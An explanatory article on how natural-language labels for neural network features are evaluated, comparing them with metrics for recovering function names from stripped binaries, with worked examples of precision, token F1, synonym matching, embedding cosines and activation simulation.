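# Scoring natural-language labels for neural network features, with lessons from function-name recovery

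## Features, functions and what a label has to do

Automated interpretability means using language models to write short, plain-language descriptions of the parts of a neural network. The kind of network behind a chatbot turns text into long lists of numbers and computes its reply from them. Researchers want to know what individual numbers in those lists respond to, but there are far too many to study by hand. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, trace the present practice to 2023, when Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to label every neuron in an older model, GPT-2 XL. Typical labels are "legal clauses" and "references to the 1980s". Such labels are hard to check because nobody has a list of the correct ones.

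Researchers on decompilation, the recovery of readable code from compiled programs, have a similar job. They have to supply new names for the parts of a program because the names its programmers chose have been lost. Their advantage is that they can take a program whose source code they have, remove the names themselves, and compare the new names with the originals. How much of that advantage carries over to neural networks depends on what each field is labelling.

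### Features and their labels

A feature is a quantity inside a network that is high on some inputs and low or zero on others. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) allows a feature to be any function that takes the network's input and returns a single number. The simplest case is a neuron, which is one number in one layer. Neurons are awkward to label because many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation, which Feldhus and Kopf repeat, is that a network stores a vast number of concepts as overlapping combinations of neurons.

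The most common remedy is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network. Researchers train it to take the list of numbers x at one layer of the language model and rewrite it as a much longer list f in which almost every entry is zero. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, describe two steps, which in simplified notation are

f = ReLU(Wx + b)  and  x̂ = Vf + c.

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, and training sets the matrices W and V and the offsets b and c. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) gives the training loss as the average of ‖x − x̂‖² + λΩ(f). The first term is the squared error in rebuilding x. Ω(f) is a penalty that favours few active entries in f, and λ sets its weight.

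Each entry of f is a feature. Kim and colleagues report that an SAE typically has between 16,384 and 262,144 features, with fewer than 1% active on any one input. They illustrate the variety with one feature that is active on "integral", "derivative" and "algebra", which a reader would label mathematics, and another that is active on "freind", "adress" and "recieve", which are related by their misspelling rather than their meaning. Neither mathematics nor spelling is part of the training objective, and the labels are added after training.

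A language model called the explainer writes the labels. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) first ran the model and its SAE over 10 million tokens (words or pieces of words) and recorded where each feature was active. For each feature, they then picked 40 excerpts of 32 tokens, marked the active tokens, noted each activation's strength, and asked the explainer for the common pattern. One feature's excerpts included "want to quickly circle back" and "were forced to retreat". The explainer's label began "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change" and then mentioned returns and reversals.

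A second language model, the scorer, then receives the label and a mix of texts and predicts where the feature is active. It may predict the feature's strength on every token (simulation), or judge whether the feature is active in whole texts (detection) or on marked tokens (fuzzing).

A label depends heavily on which excerpts the explainer sees. Paulo and colleagues found that an explainer shown only the strongest activations often writes a concise label that misses the rest of the feature's range, while excerpts drawn evenly from all strengths can lead to a label too broad to be informative. They put the cost of labelling a million features at $200. Bad labels cost as little to produce as good ones, so scoring is needed to tell them apart.

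### What compilation takes away

In a program, a function is a named block of code that does one job. A compiler translates it into machine instructions, which the processor can run without the name. *REFORGE* (Koller and Schmidt, 2026) lists names, comments and types (declarations of what kind of data a variable holds) among the information lost in compilation. With optimization on, the compiler also copies small functions into the functions that call them, merges identical code and deletes code that can never run.

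Function names can survive in the symbol table, which holds the names and addresses of functions, and in debugging information, which links the machine code to lines of source. *SK2Decompile* (2025) explains that stripping typically removes both. The resulting program, called a stripped binary, runs exactly as before.

A decompiler turns machine code back into something that resembles source code. *Symbol Preference Aware Generative Models for Recovering Variable Names from Stripped Binary* (2023) shows one short function in its original source and after decompilation. In the source, the function is `bmp_create(BMP *pb, int w, int h)`, and its first line is `pb->width = abs(w)`. In the decompiler's version, the function is `sub_401580(int64 a1, int a2, int a3)`, and that line is `*(int *)a1 = abs32(a2)`. A patient reader can still see that the code takes two absolute values, reserves some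 memory and returns 0 or −1, but has to guess that the two numbers are the width and height of a bitmap image. A better decompiler couldn't simply restore the original, because the compiled program does not in general determine a unique source, as Shimane, Yoda and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Systematic Survey of Decompilation*.

Function name recovery replaces placeholder names, which are built from a function's address, with words. *Beyond Text Matching* (Shang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of renaming `sub_401B20` to `handle_options`. The new name does not change the program's behaviour, but an analyst who sees a call to `handle_options` can guess that the function deals with the user's settings and decide whether to open it. This is useful because one binary holds hundreds of functions, as *Extending Source Code Pre-Trained Language Models to Summarise Decompiled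 Binaries* (2023) observes. The name `process_data` might be just as true of `sub_401B20`, but it would also fit a large share of the program's other functions, so the analyst would still have to open them all.

### Where a right answer comes from

To obtain correct names, Shang and colleagues compiled 51 GNU software projects with debugging information for six processor architectures and four levels of optimization. They kept an intact copy and a stripped copy of each binary. Function boundaries are the same in both copies, so they could pair each anonymous function in the stripped copy with the name its programmer chose, which serves as the reference name. This yielded 346,596 functions. Shimane and colleagues found that 89 of 116 studies applying machine learning to decompilation also support their claims by matching output against references.

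Some functions lack a reliable reference name. Koller and Schmidt compiled 15 small programs of their own and tried to match the binary functions to their source. They could do so with high confidence for 87.2% of eligible functions at the lowest optimization level and 65.9% at the highest, and the number of functions left to evaluate fell from 220 to 132. Abusabha and Hwang (2026), in *The Evolution of Binary Decompilation in the Modern Era*, list reliable ground truth as an unsolved problem in the field, partly because debugging information is often wrong or incomplete in optimized programs. Programmers also name the same thing differently, so even an accurate reference name is only one of several acceptable answers.

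In much real work there is no reference, because analysts don't have the source code for malware or a router's closed firmware. Scores that need the original name can't be used there, so Shang and colleagues tested language models as judges that rate a name from the decompiled code alone. To check the judges, they had three experts rate the same names with access to the source code, then measured how closely the judges' ratings followed the experts'. References can therefore help calibrate a score beforehand, even if none will be available where the score is used.

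Unlike a function in a stripped binary, a feature has no original name to recover, because no one wrote it. Kim and colleagues state that SAE features lack ground-truth explanations, so they rely on agreement among several explainers and several scores. Feldhus and Kopf would like a benchmark of network components with agreed "gold" descriptions, though these would record what people settled on after looking rather than an original name.

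The nearest equivalent to compiling known source code is a synthetic test, in which researchers generate data from features they have chosen and check whether an SAE finds them. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which three of four SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of the true features, while accounting for about 71% of the variance in the data. Such a test helps researchers evaluate SAEs, but it doesn't provide a correct label for any feature of a real language model.

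A label for a real feature is therefore a hypothesis about the feature's behaviour, as Lamsiyah and colleagues put it, and they grade the evidence for such hypotheses. A label that rests only on selected activating examples has weak support. The evidence is moderate if the label correctly predicts which unseen texts activate the feature and which don't. The strongest evidence comes from testing the label on near-misses and counterexamples, and from showing that it distinguishes the feature from similar ones.

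### Where the comparison breaks

The missing answer key is not the only difference between features and functions. Somebody wrote a function for a purpose, and anyone can observe its behaviour by running it. Running it can settle a disagreement about what the code does, but it doesn't score the function's name, since no test passes or fails based on that name. Researchers can also measure a feature's behaviour on any text, but nobody intended the feature to serve a purpose, so its behaviour may not correspond to one thing that a person would have a word for.

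A feature can also be active to different degrees. It may be strongly active on one word and faintly active on fifty others, and Feldhus and Kopf suggest that different strengths may represent different concepts. A short label seldom specifies which activation strengths it covers. Paulo and colleagues argue that this matters less than it seems for SAE features, because they are zero almost everywhere and most of the variation lies in whether they are active at all. They propose treating a label as a yes-or-no classifier, which is a reasonable simplification for SAE features but a riskier one for neurons.

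A feature also affects the model's output. Paulo and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words related to reputation, yet has no simple description in terms of the texts that activate it. A function name like `handle_options` covers both what goes into the function and what comes out, but a feature can need a separate label for each. A score based only on inputs will be low even for a good description of the output.

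SAEs reduce the mixing of concepts but do not eliminate it, and they introduce other problems. Kim and colleagues describe feature absorption, in which a feature appears to follow a concept but fails to activate on arbitrary exceptions, where some other feature activates instead. If a mathematics feature does not activate on "algebra" for this reason, the label "mathematics" will score lower, although no better short label exists. The score alone will not show whether the explainer or the SAE caused the error.

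A feature may not deserve a label at all. Korznikov and colleagues built SAEs with either the feature directions or the activation patterns fixed at random values, and these scored 0.87 on interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. Unlike a function, which exists however badly it is named, even a well-labelled feature could be an accident of the method that produced it.

### The statistics behind the scores

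Oikarinen and colleagues use an example with six pictures: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A neuron is active on the first three, so the right label is "pet". Any label can be read as a prediction that the neuron is active wherever the label is true.

Precision is the share of predicted inputs that are active. Recall is the share of active inputs that the label predicts. "Dog" predicts two pictures, both active, so its precision is 1. It misses the cat, the third active picture, so its recall is 2/3. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR/(P + R), which is 0.80 for "dog". Balanced accuracy is the mean of the accuracy on active inputs and the accuracy on inactive inputs, which for "dog" is the mean of 2/3 and 1, or 0.83. Correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together, with a maximum of 1.

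| Label | Precision | Recall | F1 | Balanced accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| cat | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| pet | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| animal | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.50 | undefined |

"Dog" and "cat" are too narrow because they miss inputs on which the neuron is active. "Animal" is too broad because it is also true of inputs on which the neuron is inactive, yet it has perfect recall. Its correlation with the neuron's activations is undefined because its prediction never varies. Correlation is most useful with graded predictions, where it ignores scale. If a scorer predicts 0, 5 and 10 for three tokens whose real activations are 0, 1 and 2, the correlation is 1.

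Half of the six pictures activate the neuron. That share is the base rate, and for SAE features it is tiny: Paulo and colleagues put active texts at less than 0.01% of the relevant total. Take a feature with a base rate of exactly 0.01%, and a label that is true of every active text and of 1% of the silent ones. In a test with 100 active and 100 silent texts the label raises one false alarm, and its precision is 99%. In a million ordinary texts there are still 100 active ones, but now about 10,000 false alarms, and precision drops to 1%. In general, with base rate b, recall r and false-alarm rate q,

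precision = rb / (rb + q(1 − b)).

Recall and balanced accuracy are the same in both tests. A precision or F1 score means little unless the reader knows the mix of texts used to calculate it.

Work on function names defines precision and recall differently. *Source Code Foundation Models are Transferable Binary Analysis Knowledge Bases* (2024) computes them over the words in a name. If the predicted name is `parse_options` and the reference is `handle_options`, one of the two words matches, so precision and recall are both 0.5.

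A score is valid if it measures the quality of the label, and reliable if it stays the same when irrelevant choices change. The number of words in a label is a perfectly reliable score, but it has no validity as a measure of truth. A scorer that gives the same label 0.9 one day and 0.5 the next, on the same texts, is unreliable, so a single score from it is weak evidence of the label's quality.

Four questions apply to any such score: what it measures, how it fails and on which labels, how closely it agrees with people who have examined the feature or function themselves, and whether a broad label can score highest. The first question matters because predicting activity, matching a programmer's choice of words and helping an analyst are separate achievements. The last matters because Feldhus and Kopf note that language models often write overly broad summaries, and a score that ranks "animal"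 or `process_data` highest rewards explainers for doing so. On the rating scale of Shang and colleagues, a name that is basically correct but too broad gets three points out of five.

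## Comparing a label with a reference name

When researchers have a function's original name, they can score a new name by comparing the two. For example, if a programmer called a function `get_hash_value`, one tool might propose `get_value` and another `lookup_digest`. A hash, or digest, is a short code that a program computes from data so that it can recognise the data later. Nearly all the scores in common use rate `get_value` higher, although an analyst would learn more from `lookup_digest` because a large program has many functions that get a value.

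*How Developers Choose Names*, by Feitelson, Mizrahi and colleagues, helps explain this. They gave 334 students and professional programmers short programming scenarios and asked most of them to name the variables and functions. They came to see naming as three choices: which concepts to include, which word to use for each concept, and how to arrange the words. Two programmers can differ on any of these and both choose a good name. The scores below vary in which of these differences they penalize.

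### Counting shared letters

Exact match gives 1 if the two names are identical and 0 otherwise. Researchers usually tidy the names first. Koller and Schmidt convert the names to lower case and remove separators, so that `getHashValue` counts as identical to `get_hash_value`. Even so, the seven language models they tested matched the original name for only 1.9% to 7.1% of functions. Both names in the example get 0, as would `print_banner`, so exact match gives a nearly correct name the same score as an unrelated one.

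Edit distance gives partial credit. It is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into the other. To get a similarity between 0 and 1, researchers divide it by the length of the longer string and subtract the result from 1:

similarity = 1 − d(a, b) / max(|a|, |b|).

Without underscores, the reference is `gethashvalue`, with 12 letters. Deleting "hash" turns it into `getvalue`, so the distance is 4 and the similarity is 0.67. Turning it into `lookupdigest`, which also has 12 letters, takes at least 12 edits, as many as replacing every letter, so the similarity is 0.

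Some letter-based scores give credit for coincidences. Munk and Feitelson (2022), in *When Are Names Similar Or the Same?*, discuss the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of letters that occurs in the same order in both strings, with gaps allowed. All the letters of "strange match" occur in order in "stop rampant germs at church", so the two look like a perfect match to the algorithm, though no reader would connect them. A tool in Python's standard library avoids some of this by looking for unbroken runs. It finds the longest run that the strings share, does the same on either side of it, and computes

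ratio = 2m / (|a| + |b|),

where m is the number of matched letters. `getvalue` gets 16/20, or 0.80. `lookupdigest` gets 6/24, or 0.25, because "digest" happens to contain "ge" and then an "s", which also appear in that order in `gethashvalue`. That digests and hashes are the same thing plays no part in it. Munk and Feitelson also found that the tool can give a different result when the two names change places, which is awkward for a measure of similarity.

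Character n-gram scores compare overlapping strings of n characters. For n = 3, the reference name `gethashvalue` contains ten such strings (get, eth, tha and so on). The label `getvalue` contains six, four of which are also in the reference, so precision is 4/6, recall is 4/10, and F1 is 0.50. The label `lookupdigest` shares no strings with the reference. An advantage of these scores is that they don't require splitting names into words.

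The choice among letter-based scores can change which model looks better. *Source Code Foundation Models are Transferable Binary Analysis Knowledge Bases* scores predicted function names by shared words and by character versions of BLEU, ROUGE-L and METEOR, three scores developed for translations and summaries. BLEU is based on n-gram precision, and ROUGE-L on the longest common subsequence. Working from decompiled code alone, Claude 3 Haiku beat GPT-3.5 on shared words (17.9 against 17.2 out of 100) and on BLEU (13.2 against 11.9), but GPT-3.5 did better on ROUGE-L (45.1 against 40.7) and on METEOR. Both models are old and the gaps are small. The scores also aren't on comparable scales. GPT-3.5's 45.1 on ROUGE-L looks much better than its 17.2 on shared words, but both come from the same predictions, and some of the ROUGE-L score will come from letters that unrelated English words share.

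### Counting shared words

The most common approach splits each name into words, or tokens, and compares the two sets. If W is the set of words in the reference and Ŵ the set in the predicted name, then

precision = |W ∩ Ŵ| / |Ŵ|  and  recall = |W ∩ Ŵ| / |W|,

and F1 combines the two as before. Both words of `get_value` are in the reference, so its precision is 1. It has two of the three reference words, so its recall is 2/3 and its F1 is 0.80. `lookup_digest` has no word in common with the reference and scores 0.

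Any name made only of reference words has perfect precision, even if it is uninformative. If the reference has n words and the prediction consists of k of them, F1 is 2k/(n + k). For a three-word reference containing both `get` and `hash`, either word alone would score 0.50, although `hash` is a far more useful name.

Comparing names as sets of words ignores word order. This is usually helpful, since `init_tree` and `tree_init` mean the same thing. But *XFL* (Patrick-Evans, Dannehl and Kinder, 2021) gives the pair `index_to_dir_list` and `dir_list_to_index`, which would get an F1 of 1 even though the two functions do opposite jobs. The paper's system, also called XFL (extreme function labelling), predicts a set of words for each function and then arranges them into a name. For the function `make_smooth_colormap`, it produced `make_random_color_map`. Three of the four words match, so the name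 scores 0.75 under ordinary token matching, but the wrong word is the one that distinguishes this colour map from others.

The scores also depend on how a program splits the names. Patrick-Evans and Dannehl's group wrote rules that separate words at underscores and capitals, expand common abbreviations, and look for English words in what remains. Two members of the group checked 385 names by hand and judged 80% of the splits perfect and 95% at least reasonable. One failure was `fstarpu_matrix`, which the rules split into "fs", "tarp" and "matrix", so a model that predicted the correct word there would lose points.

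On Koller and Schmidt's 15 small programs, mean token F1 for the seven models ranged from about 0.18 to 0.29. The median was 0, so for more than half of the functions the model's first choice shared no word with the original name. Koller and Schmidt call token F1 a lower bound on how much meaning the models recover, because good names like `lookup_digest` can score 0. But token F1 can also overstate how much they recover, since a name like `make_random_color_map` gets more credit than it deserves.

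### Giving rare words more weight

An obvious repair is to make `hash` count for more than `get`. If each word t has a weight w(t) that is larger for rarer words, weighted recall is

Σ w(t) over the matched reference words / Σ w(t) over all the reference words,

and weighted precision is the same sum of matches divided by the weights of the predicted words.

Patrick-Evans and colleagues do weight rare words, but only while training XFL. Their reason has little to do with vague names. A programmer who writes `delete` could just as well have written `erase`, so the reference leaves out words that would also have been correct, and they assume that this happens more often to rare words. They estimate the probability p that a suitable word actually appears in the reference, and multiply the reward for predicting it correctly by 1/p. With the constants they fitted to 741,724 functions from the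 Debian operating system, the weight of a word that occurs in N functions works out at roughly

1/p ≈ 1 + 15/√N.

`get` occurs more than 36,000 times and so has a weight of about 1.1. A word that occurs 100 times has a weight of 2.5.

Suppose that `hash` is such a word and that `value` is as common as `get`. `get_value` then recovers 2.2 of a total weight of 4.7, so its recall falls from 0.67 to 0.47 and its F1 from 0.80 to 0.64. Steeper weights would lower its F1 further. Weighting doesn't help `lookup_digest`, which still scores 0 because it has no matching word.

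XFL's published results don't use these weights. To calculate precision, recall and F1, Patrick-Evans and colleagues add up the correct and incorrect words across all functions before dividing, a method called micro-averaging. Each `get` that XFL recovers counts as much as each rare word it recovers, so common words dominate the total. Macro-averaging instead scores each word separately and takes the mean, which gives a rare word as much influence as `get`. The researchers rejected it because it gives skewed results when some words are thousands of times more frequent than others.

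They also restrict the vocabulary to the most frequent words, 1,024 of them for the main comparison, and drop any rarer word from the reference before scoring. This is the opposite of giving rare words more weight, but there is a case for it. Under the formula above, a word that occurs only once would have a weight of more than 13, so a typing error or a project's private abbreviation could outweigh the rest of the name combined.

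XFL had an F1 of 0.68 on Debian programs, but 0.24 when the researchers tested it only on function names that did not occur in the training data. The words that the tested tools commonly recovered from these new names included `get`, `set`, `new` and `free`, so part of the 0.24 comes from words that carry little information. An older tool called Punstrip can only choose among whole names from its training data, so it can never predict a new name exactly. It still had an F1 of 0.12 on the same test because old and new names share some words.

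### Accepting synonyms

The trouble with `lookup_digest` is that its words are different, even though its concepts are nearly the same. Synonym-aware matching is meant for such cases. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Unleashing the Power of Generative Model in Recovering Variable Names*, use a method from SymLM, an earlier tool for naming functions. SymLM came with clusters of related words, which its developers derived from a large collection of source code, and with rules that match words by edit distance, for instance to catch abbreviations. Writing ŵ ≃ w when two words count as equivalent, Xu and colleagues define

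precision = |{ŵ ∈ Ŵ : ŵ ≃ w for some w ∈ W}| / |Ŵ|,

and recall as the same count divided by |W|.

If the clusters pair `lookup` with `get` and `digest` with `hash`, both predicted words match. Precision is 1, recall is 2/3, and F1 is 0.80, the same as for `get_value`. If they pair only `digest` with `hash`, F1 is 0.40. So the score depends on which words the clusters pair, and even perfect clusters only produce a tie with `get_value`.

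The recall formula is also flawed because it can give values above 1. Its numerator counts predicted words, but its denominator counts reference words. If the reference is `hash` and the prediction is `hash_digest`, two predicted words match one reference word, so recall is 2. Counting matched reference words in the numerator would fix this.

Munk and Feitelson give identical words a credit of 1, similarly spelled words between 2/3 and 1, and synonyms 2/3. The score is twice the total credit divided by the combined number of words in the two names. `get_value` gets 2 × 2/5, or 0.80, and `lookup_digest` gets 2 × (4/3)/5, or 0.53. Their software also adds a bonus when matching words stay next to each other, which would narrow the gap. Giving synonyms less credit is reasonable for measuring how alike two names look to a person, but it's a handicap for judging whether a name is apt.

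Word-by-word matching also fails when one programmer uses two words where another uses one. Xu and colleagues mention `wait_sec` and `timeout`, which mean much the same, although neither `wait` nor `sec` is equivalent to `timeout`.

| Score, with `get_hash_value` as the reference | `get_value` | `lookup_digest` |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0 | 0 |
| Edit similarity | 0.67 | 0 |
| Shared runs of letters | 0.80 | 0.25 |
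| Three-character strings, F1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Token F1 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Token F1, rare words weighted | 0.64 | 0 |
| Token F1, synonyms accepted | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Token F1, rare words weighted and synonyms accepted | 0.64 | 0.87 |

The better name scores clearly higher only in the last row, which assumes that the synonym list contains both relevant pairs. Neither Patrick-Evans and colleagues nor Xu and colleagues report a score that combines the two corrections.

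### Embedding cosines need a baseline

Embeddings promise to do without lists of synonyms. An encoder is a model that turns a text into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings tend to get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors u and v,

cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

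Koller and Schmidt used this method to rescore all 4,837 predictions from their seven models. They first tried CodeBERT, an encoder trained on source code, and checked whether it gave higher cosines to matched pairs of names than to mismatched ones. This is usually measured by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen matched pair scores higher than a randomly chosen mismatched pair, which is 0.5 for guessing. CodeBERT reached 0.64, and 0.66 after a correction for how its vectors crowd into a narrow range of directions. A small general-purpose sentence encoder, bge-small, reached 0.78, which still means it ranked the wrong pair first more than a fifth of the time. It may have done better than CodeBERT because a function name, once split into words, is more like an English phrase than a line of code.

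The mismatched pairs also help in interpreting a given cosine. With bge-small, two names picked at random have an average cosine of 0.53, and one random pair in twenty has a cosine above 0.65. Many unrelated pairs therefore score 0.60 or higher, which a reader could mistake for a sign that a predicted name is roughly right. The average for random pairs also depends on how widely an encoder spreads its vectors, so a cosine of 0.60 means different things for different encoders. Wainakh, Rauf and Pradel (2019) note in *IdBench* that a cosine of 0.3 can be high or low depending on the encoder, so they compare only the order in which an encoder ranks pairs. Reporting the share of random pairs that a cosine exceeds would also work, and would be easier to read.

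Koller and Schmidt did this for the predictions with a token F1 of 0. Of these, 19.3% had a cosine above 0.65, compared with the 5% expected by chance. From the difference, they conclude that about one in seven of the apparent failures was a good name, such as "matrix multiplication" for a function called "mat multiply". The remaining failures had an average cosine of 0.54, almost exactly that of random pairs. On this estimate, about 8% of all predictions are good names that token F1 scores as 0. The seven models ranked in a similar order under token F1 and the cosine, with a correlation of 0.86 between the two rankings.

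On this small benchmark, most names that share no word with the reference are unrelated to it, and cases like `lookup_digest` are a minority. The figure of one in seven is probably too high, because two names with a cosine above 0.65 are closer than most random pairs but can still differ in meaning.

### Related is not the same as similar

The names `rows` and `columns` are closely related, but swapping them would break a program. Wainakh and colleagues built a benchmark around this distinction. They made 300 pairs from names in 50,000 JavaScript files and recruited 500 developers to rate how related the two names in a pair are and whether one could replace the other. After discarding unreliable raters, they averaged the remaining ratings into scores from 0 to 1.

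| Pair | Relatedness | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| `substr`, `substring` | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| `reset`, `clear` | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| `count`, `total` | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| `setMinutes`, `setSeconds` | 0.91 | 0.22 |
| `rows`, `columns` | 0.88 | 0.08 |

They then tested five kinds of embedding and two kinds of string distance. The best embedding was a version of FastText, which builds a name's vector from pieces of the name. Its correlation with the developers' ratings was up to 0.74 for relatedness and up to 0.38 for similarity, which is what matters for scoring names. Plain string distances reached 0.32 for similarity, so training an embedding brought only a small improvement. A model that combined all seven methods did better than any one of them, by 19% for similarity on the largest version of the benchmark.

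The gap exists because embeddings of this kind are learned from context. `minText` and `maxText` appear in similar places in programs, so they get similar vectors, as do `setInterval` and `clearInterval`. A predicted function name can therefore have a high cosine similarity to a reference name with the opposite meaning.

Wainakh and colleagues also looked separately at pairs in which one name is the other plus an extra word, such as `id` and `sessionid`. Most of the methods did badly on these pairs, particularly for similarity. `get_value` and `get_hash_value` are such a pair, so a cosine may be least reliable for judging whether a name is too general. Each group they examined separately had only 7 to 22 pairs. The encoders date from 2019, and newer ones may do better, but that would need testing on pairs like these.

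One response is to train an encoder on the kind of text it will judge. VarCLR, for example, is trained on variable names. This should bring its similarity scores closer to programmers' judgments, but like any other encoder, it still needs a baseline from random pairs and a test on pairs that are related but not interchangeable.

### How good is the reference?

All these scores assume that the programmer's own name is the standard to aim for. Feitelson and colleagues measured how often a second programmer would have chosen the same one. In their first experiment, 234 people answered questions about scenarios such as a lift, a credit card scheme and a mouse in a maze. If a share pᵢ of the respondents chose name i, the chance that two of them agree is

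Σ pᵢ².

This ranged from 2.5% to 64.6% across 47 versions of the questions, according to the authors' summary, with a median of 6.9%. The highest figure was for a data structure that represents a maze, which 28 of 35 people called "maze". For functions, the figures ranged from 2.4% to 19.5%.

Even these numbers are too high, because the formula counts each answer as agreeing with itself. One question asked for a function that calculates how many ice cream sandwiches a shop can make, and 47 people gave it 44 different names. The formula gives 2.4% agreement, but only three of the 1,081 possible pairs of people, or 0.3%, chose the same name.

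A low exact-match rate is weak evidence of bad names. The models Koller and Schmidt tested matched the reference name exactly only 2% to 7% of the time, but programmers agree with each other about as rarely. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since the programmers read a plain description of the task and the models had to work from decompiled code.

Scores that give partial credit have the same problem to a lesser degree. Respondents' two most popular name patterns for the largest number of benefits a credit card holder can earn in a month were `max_benefits` and `max_benefits_per_month`. If one is the reference and the other the prediction, token F1 is 0.67. Synonyms and embeddings can't fully fix this, because the programmers disagreed about whether the name should include the month. Any benchmark would be more useful if it also reported the average score of one programmer's names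 against another's. Without that score, we can't tell how much room for improvement a model with an F1 of 0.5 has.

The wording of the task also affects the name people choose. Most of the respondents were native Hebrew speakers with fluent English, and the researchers described some scenarios in one language and some in the other. Nearly everyone who read the English word "benefit" used it in their names, while those who read the Hebrew description chose among "treat", "gift", "bonus" and several others, as well as the Hebrew word itself. A programmer's choice similarly depends on documents, conversations and habits that are absent from the compiled program. Koller and Schmidt report that the median stripped function contains only two meaningful names of any kind that a model could use as hints.

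Xu and colleagues' results show that scores depend heavily on familiarity with such habits. They tested their system GenNm, which names variables rather than functions, on programs from the Linux distribution Gentoo. Its precision, with synonyms accepted, was 41.2% overall, 44.7% for programs from projects also represented in the training data, and 29.5% for programs from other projects. For variables whose original name did not occur in the training data, precision was 22.8%, compared with 8.5% for VarBERT, an older system that can only pick from a fixed list of names.

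This drop could mean that GenNm understands unfamiliar code less well and gives it worse names, or that its names are nearly as good but further from what an unusual programmer happened to write. The score is the same either way. In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, the programmer called a block of memory `packet`, because the program sends it over a network, and VarBERT called it `buffer`. In the training data, `buffer` appears in that position more than 500 times and `packet` only 25 times. Here the reference is more informative, and the model has fallen back on a vague but common word. In a case like `lookup_digest`, the problem is the reference. Telling these cases apart requires a person, or at least a judge that looks at the code.

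Another way to allow for several good answers is to accept several guesses. Koller and Schmidt asked each model for three names and scored the best of them. This raised token F1 for 13.6% to 26.7% of functions, depending on the model. The best of three can never score lower than the first choice, and picking it requires knowing the reference, so the gain is an upper limit on what an analyst would get from a shortlist. They also tried to pick the best candidate automatically by comparing the candidates with names left in the decompiled code, but the result was slightly worse than keeping the model's first choice.

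Abusabha and Hwang conclude from their survey of decompilation research that similarity to a reference is convenient to measure but does not guarantee that the output is correct or readable. Only experiments with people can show how closely these scores follow experts' ratings and whether higher-scoring names help anyone understand a program. Feitelson and colleagues offer one reason to expect similarity scores to differ from how well people understand names. Their respondents seldom chose the same name, but most understood names that others had chosen.

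### What carries over to features

A feature has no original name, so none of these methods can score a new label for it directly. They are still useful for comparing two labels, for example from two different explainers, or from two runs of one explainer to check its stability.

Feature labels are phrases rather than names of two or three words, which makes shared words an even poorer guide to shared meaning. "References to the 1980s" and "references to the 1890s" describe different centuries but share three of four words, which gives a token F1 of 0.75. "Dates from the Reagan decade" shares only "the" with "references to the 1980s" and scores 0.22. Embeddings should cope better with the paraphrase, but the figures of 0.53 and 0.65 come from function names and do not apply here. Researchers comparing feature labels need to compute a baseline from random pairs of feature labels. This baseline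 may well be higher, because many labels start with stock phrases like "references to" or "words related to". Researchers also need to watch for the problem that Wainakh and colleagues found. A label about opening quotation marks and one about closing quotation marks are closely related, but if both are meant to describe the same feature, at least one is wrong.

Researchers can also use the scores to test an explainer on parts of a network whose function is already known. A network that sorts pictures into categories has one output for each category, so the correct label for the "cat" output is "cat". Synthetic data can also provide correct labels. Researchers withhold the correct label, ask the explainer for its own, and compare the two. An explainer that fails this test is unlikely to do well elsewhere. Passing is less conclusive, because units with a known function tend to correspond to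 things people already have words for, and many SAE features don't.

For a new feature, agreement between labels does not show that they are correct. If two explainers both give the label "animal" to the neuron that is active on pictures of pets, the labels match perfectly on every score in this section, but both are too broad. The scores compare only the text of the labels. To find the error, someone has to use the label to predict which pictures activate the neuron, then check those predictions against the activations.

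## Predicting activations from a label

The scorer is nearly always a language model, because people couldn't make enough predictions to cover a million features. It is given the label and some texts, and predicts the feature's activations without seeing them. Researchers then compare its predictions with the activations they recorded when they ran the network on the same texts. The recorded activations serve as the reference, as the programmer's name for a function does in function-name recovery. Each function has only one such name, but researchers can record activations for any text.

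The drawback is that the score depends on the scorer as well as the label. When Paulo and colleagues had different models score the same labels, the median fuzzing score was 0.76 with Llama 70B and 0.70 with the much smaller Llama 8B. Another worry is that a label might help a language model predict activations in a way that no person could follow. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) report in *Automated Interpretability*, a set of class notes, that the inventors of simulation checked for this and found that people preferred the labels with higher scores.

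All the methods can be illustrated with one label, which Paulo and colleagues use in their instructions to the scorer: "Words related to American football positions, specifically the tight end position." A tight end lines up at the end of the offensive line and both blocks and catches passes.

### Simulation

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced simulation for the neurons of GPT-2 XL. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, applied it to SAE features and set out the steps:

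1. Take a 64-token fragment from each of the first 50,000 lines of a collection of web text. Record the feature's activation on every token and rescale it to a whole number from 0 to 10.
2. Pick the 20 fragments with the highest activations, and show five of them to the explainer, which writes the label.
3. For the test, take another five of the top fragments and five random ones in which the activation varies at least a little. This gives 640 tokens.
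4. Have the scorer predict the activation on each of these tokens from the label.
5. Calculate the correlation between the predictions and the real activations.

Using only the random fragments in step 3 would be a fairer test, but most features are active so rarely that a few random fragments would probably contain no strong activation. Cunningham and colleagues therefore use the mixture, a method known as top-and-random scoring.

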